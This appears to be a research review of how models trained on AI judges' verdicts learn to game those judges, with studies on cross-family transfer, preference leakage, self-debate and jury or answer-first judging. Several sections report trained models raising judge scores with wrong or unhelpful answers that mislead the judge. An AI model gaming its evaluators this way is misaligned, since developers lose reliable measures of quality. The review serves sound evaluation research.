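Flat or falling scores from the held-out judge are therefore a useful warning. Rising scores don't prove that the answers improved, because a weakness the judges share would raise them too.

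### A gain that held up

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite the instructions of a research agent that runs on GPT-5.4. A reward between 0 and 1 for correct answers with sound citations guided the rewriting, and OpenAI models did most of the judging. On 500 tasks about new topics, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781.

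Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the reports on 12 tasks. Its scores rose by 0.129, while the OpenAI judges' scores rose by 0.069 on the same tasks. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was larger with Claude, but the result gives no sign that the changes raised scores only with OpenAI's models.

Other evidence suggests a real improvement in quality. A program, not a judge, checked whether the cited pages existed, and this part of the reward rose from 0.83 to 0.91 on 200 tasks. Many of the new instructions were sensible, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. On 100 tasks, a version that kept only such general rules achieved 57% of the gain, although that smaller gain could be due to chance.

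The search used only 240 runs, so the agent probably had fewer chances to learn the judges' quirks than a model whose weights change over thousands of answers. GPT-5.5 also received a separate score for each aspect of the citations, with the judges' reasons. When it received only a single total, rewards on new tasks fell by 0.021 instead of rising by 0.075.

### Scores that rise only with the training judge

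In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of the opposite result. They fine-tuned Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, trained three small Llama and Qwen models on those judges' scores, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the three models' outputs.

When the Qwen judges gave scores without reasoning first, they eventually gave most of the trained models the top score of 9. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

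The judges had looked reliable before training. On a fixed set of answers, the largest one agreed with gpt-oss-120b at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88. But training changes the answers a judge has to score, because the model produces many kinds of answer and learns to favor those the judge overrates, including kinds that were rare in the fixed set.

Liu and colleagues also tried a Qwen3 model as a judge without fine-tuning it on gpt-oss-120b's scores. It reasoned before scoring, but the models trained on its scores improved very little. In all these comparisons, gpt-oss-120b was much larger than the training judges, so the difference in family may not be the main reason the scores diverged.

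### Errors that carry over to other families

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found errors that did mislead judges from other families. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using each model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The table shows how three judges responded to the 4-billion-parameter model's answers before and after training. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

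| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 72% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 54% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 81% → 93% |

The model's real accuracy stayed at about 20%. A developer who used Llama as the held-out judge would have seen a gain of 4 points, and one who used Gemma would have seen a gain of 12. Both might have concluded that training had worked, although less well than the training judge's scores indicated.

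Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found less transfer on the same set of problems. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against separate judges, and measured the damage as follows:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted after training − share before) / (1 − share before)

Wang gave Llama 3.2 3B wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges, and measured the fooled fraction. This fraction is 0.5 if a judge accepted 40% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards. When the training judge had 1.5 billion parameters, Llama's fooled fraction was 0.05 for answers from the smaller trained model and −0.18 for answers from the larger one. The negative figure means that Llama accepted these answers less often than it had accepted wrong answers before training. When the training judge had 3 or 7 billion parameters, the figures were between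 0.07 and 0.36.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhou's results convert to a fooled fraction of 0.17 for Llama and 0.65 for Gemma. The Llama figure is within Wang's range for the two larger training judges, and Wang didn't test Gemma. The comparison is rough because Zhou's figures cover all wrong answers, while Wang's cover only those that had fooled the training judge.

The strength of the training judge may explain why transfer varied within Wang's study. A weak judge may have so many weaknesses of its own that a model can raise its score without finding any that other judges share. By the end of training, the smallest Qwen judge accepted 98% or 99% of wrong answers, compared with about half for the largest. But Wang's reading of the answers doesn't support the simplest version of this explanation, because arithmetic slips, which a weak judge might easily miss, were about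 as common with the smallest judge (10 of 40 answers) as with the largest (9 of 40). Some answers counted as fooling the largest judge were also correct but had been misread by the grading program, so the transfer may look larger than it was.

Zhou's models also had more room to get worse by this measure, because a judge's acceptance rate can exceed a model's real accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. The gap reached 74 points when accuracy was about 20%, but only 9 points when Zhou let the same model reason and its accuracy started at 84%. Training on a judge's verdicts is therefore riskiest on problems the model usually fails, which are also the ones developers most want it to improve on.

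Chance also affects whether a model learns to fool its judge. In Zhou's five training runs with a Gemma model, three did and two didn't. A Qwen judge checked two of those three runs and accepted more wrong answers after training (62% and 64%, up from 35%).

Wang's results also show that choosing a training judge from another family isn't enough to keep it from being fooled. All the trained models were from the Qwen family, yet among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge was fooled least. Its fooled fraction settled at 0.37, compared with 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's model. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less.

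As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. This raised the larger trained model's accuracy by 5.4 points, while no model trained on a judge's verdicts gained more than 4 points on average. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judge.

### High scores for unhelpful answers

Shared weaknesses can matter even more when there is no answer key. In a second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Qwen judges reasoned before scoring and had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. This time gpt-oss-120b gave the trained models higher and higher scores. The researchers read more than 100 answers from a trained Llama model and found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user had asked.

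Answers from the trained Llama model also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time. This ranked the Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5. The two trained Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the same training doesn't always produce answers that mislead GPT-4.1.

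This only partly tests transfer between families, because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and the Qwen judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b. That training seems to matter. One Qwen judge, with 4 billion parameters, had learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and another, with 8 billion, had learned only its scores. Both agreed with gpt-oss-120b equally well, with an alpha of 0.86, but only the models trained with the first judge kept getting high scores from gpt-oss-120b. A held-out judge from a third developer, such as Claude or Gemini, would have been a better check.

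### Preference leakage

A model can also pick up a judge's preferences without being trained on its scores. Developers often train a "student" model on text written by a larger model. If the larger model or a related one later judges the student, it may overrate answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a clear bias in each judge towards the student related to it. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for certain types of question, and it was hard to detect, especially on subjective questions.

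Suppose a developer trains two copies of a Llama model, one on text written by GPT and one on text written by Claude, then has GPT and Claude each judge which copy's answers are better. GPT gives the GPT-trained copy 60% of the wins, and Claude gives it 44%. Both judges read the same answers, so the 16-point gap must come from the judges.

Preference leakage resembles the family preference that judges show at evaluation time, but sorting models by developer won't reveal it. Both students in the example are Llama models, so a GPT judge would seem unrelated to them. A held-out judge should therefore be unrelated to the model it is judging, the training judge, and the source of the training text. Developers don't always disclose enough for others to check this.

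### Learning to debate with copies of oneself

Training can also make a model depend on its own family if the model practises only with copies of itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to debate this way in *Learning from Self-Debate*. Each model first answered a mathematics problem eight times. A program then picked two of the answers and prompted the model to compare them and answer again. In the more successful version of the training, the program picked the two most common conflicting answers. The reward in both rounds depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so the model couldn't learn a judge's preferences.

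In teams of copies of Qwen3 4B, the training increased changes from a wrong answer to a right one from 5.3% to 9.4% and reduced changes from a right answer to a wrong one from 3.3% to 2.2%. The table shows how five-member teams of different models did on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Team | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3 4B and two Qwen2.5 3B, no self-debate training | 49.9% | 52.4% |
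| The same models, all with self-debate training | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| Three Qwen3 4B and two Qwen2.5 3B, with two versions of the training | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| Five Qwen3 4B, three of them with self-debate training | 54.0% | 56.9% |

The rise from 52.4% to 56.9% overstates the benefit, because the team with the highest score did not include the weaker Qwen2.5 model. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, where the same models gained 3.0 points. More than half of that gain came from one test, AIME 2025, where the 6.7-point difference amounts to two problems out of 30.

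The results suggest that self-debate training still helps when a team includes an older and weaker model. But the study used only Qwen models, so it is unknown whether the benefit would hold in a debate with Claude, GPT or Llama, whose arguments may be quite different from those the model practised on.

### Training on a mixed jury

Training a model on the verdicts of several judges instead of one does not always stop it from adapting to them. Zhou trained a model on the verdicts of a jury of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all three did. Before training, the jury accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers. Afterwards it accepted 73%, and the model was no more accurate.

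A unanimous jury rewards an answer only if every member accepts it, so it should discourage a model from catering to one judge's tastes. But it still rewards wrong answers that all three judges accept, and training makes those more common. A larger Qwen judge that wasn't on the jury also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. That judge is related to both the trained model and one of the jurors, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge from a fourth family would have rated these answers. The experiment also covers only small models and school mathematics.

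When the Qwen model was trained on a Llama judge's verdicts instead of its own, the judge's acceptance rate after training still exceeded real accuracy by 40 points, compared with 61 points when the model judged itself.

Changing how the judge worked helped much more than changing its family. A Qwen judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to solve the problem itself before scoring. When it had to write down its own answer first and could accept only a matching one, it accepted 1.2%. The same requirement reduced a Llama judge's rate to 3.5%. Zhou also trained a model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy didn't improve.

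This method needs a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer short enough to compare. On programming problems, it made the weakest judge worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. A judge from another family may still help here if it makes fewer of the same mistakes as the trained model. For essays and research reports, which have no single answer for the judge to write down first, a developer still needs people to compare a sample of answers from before and after training.
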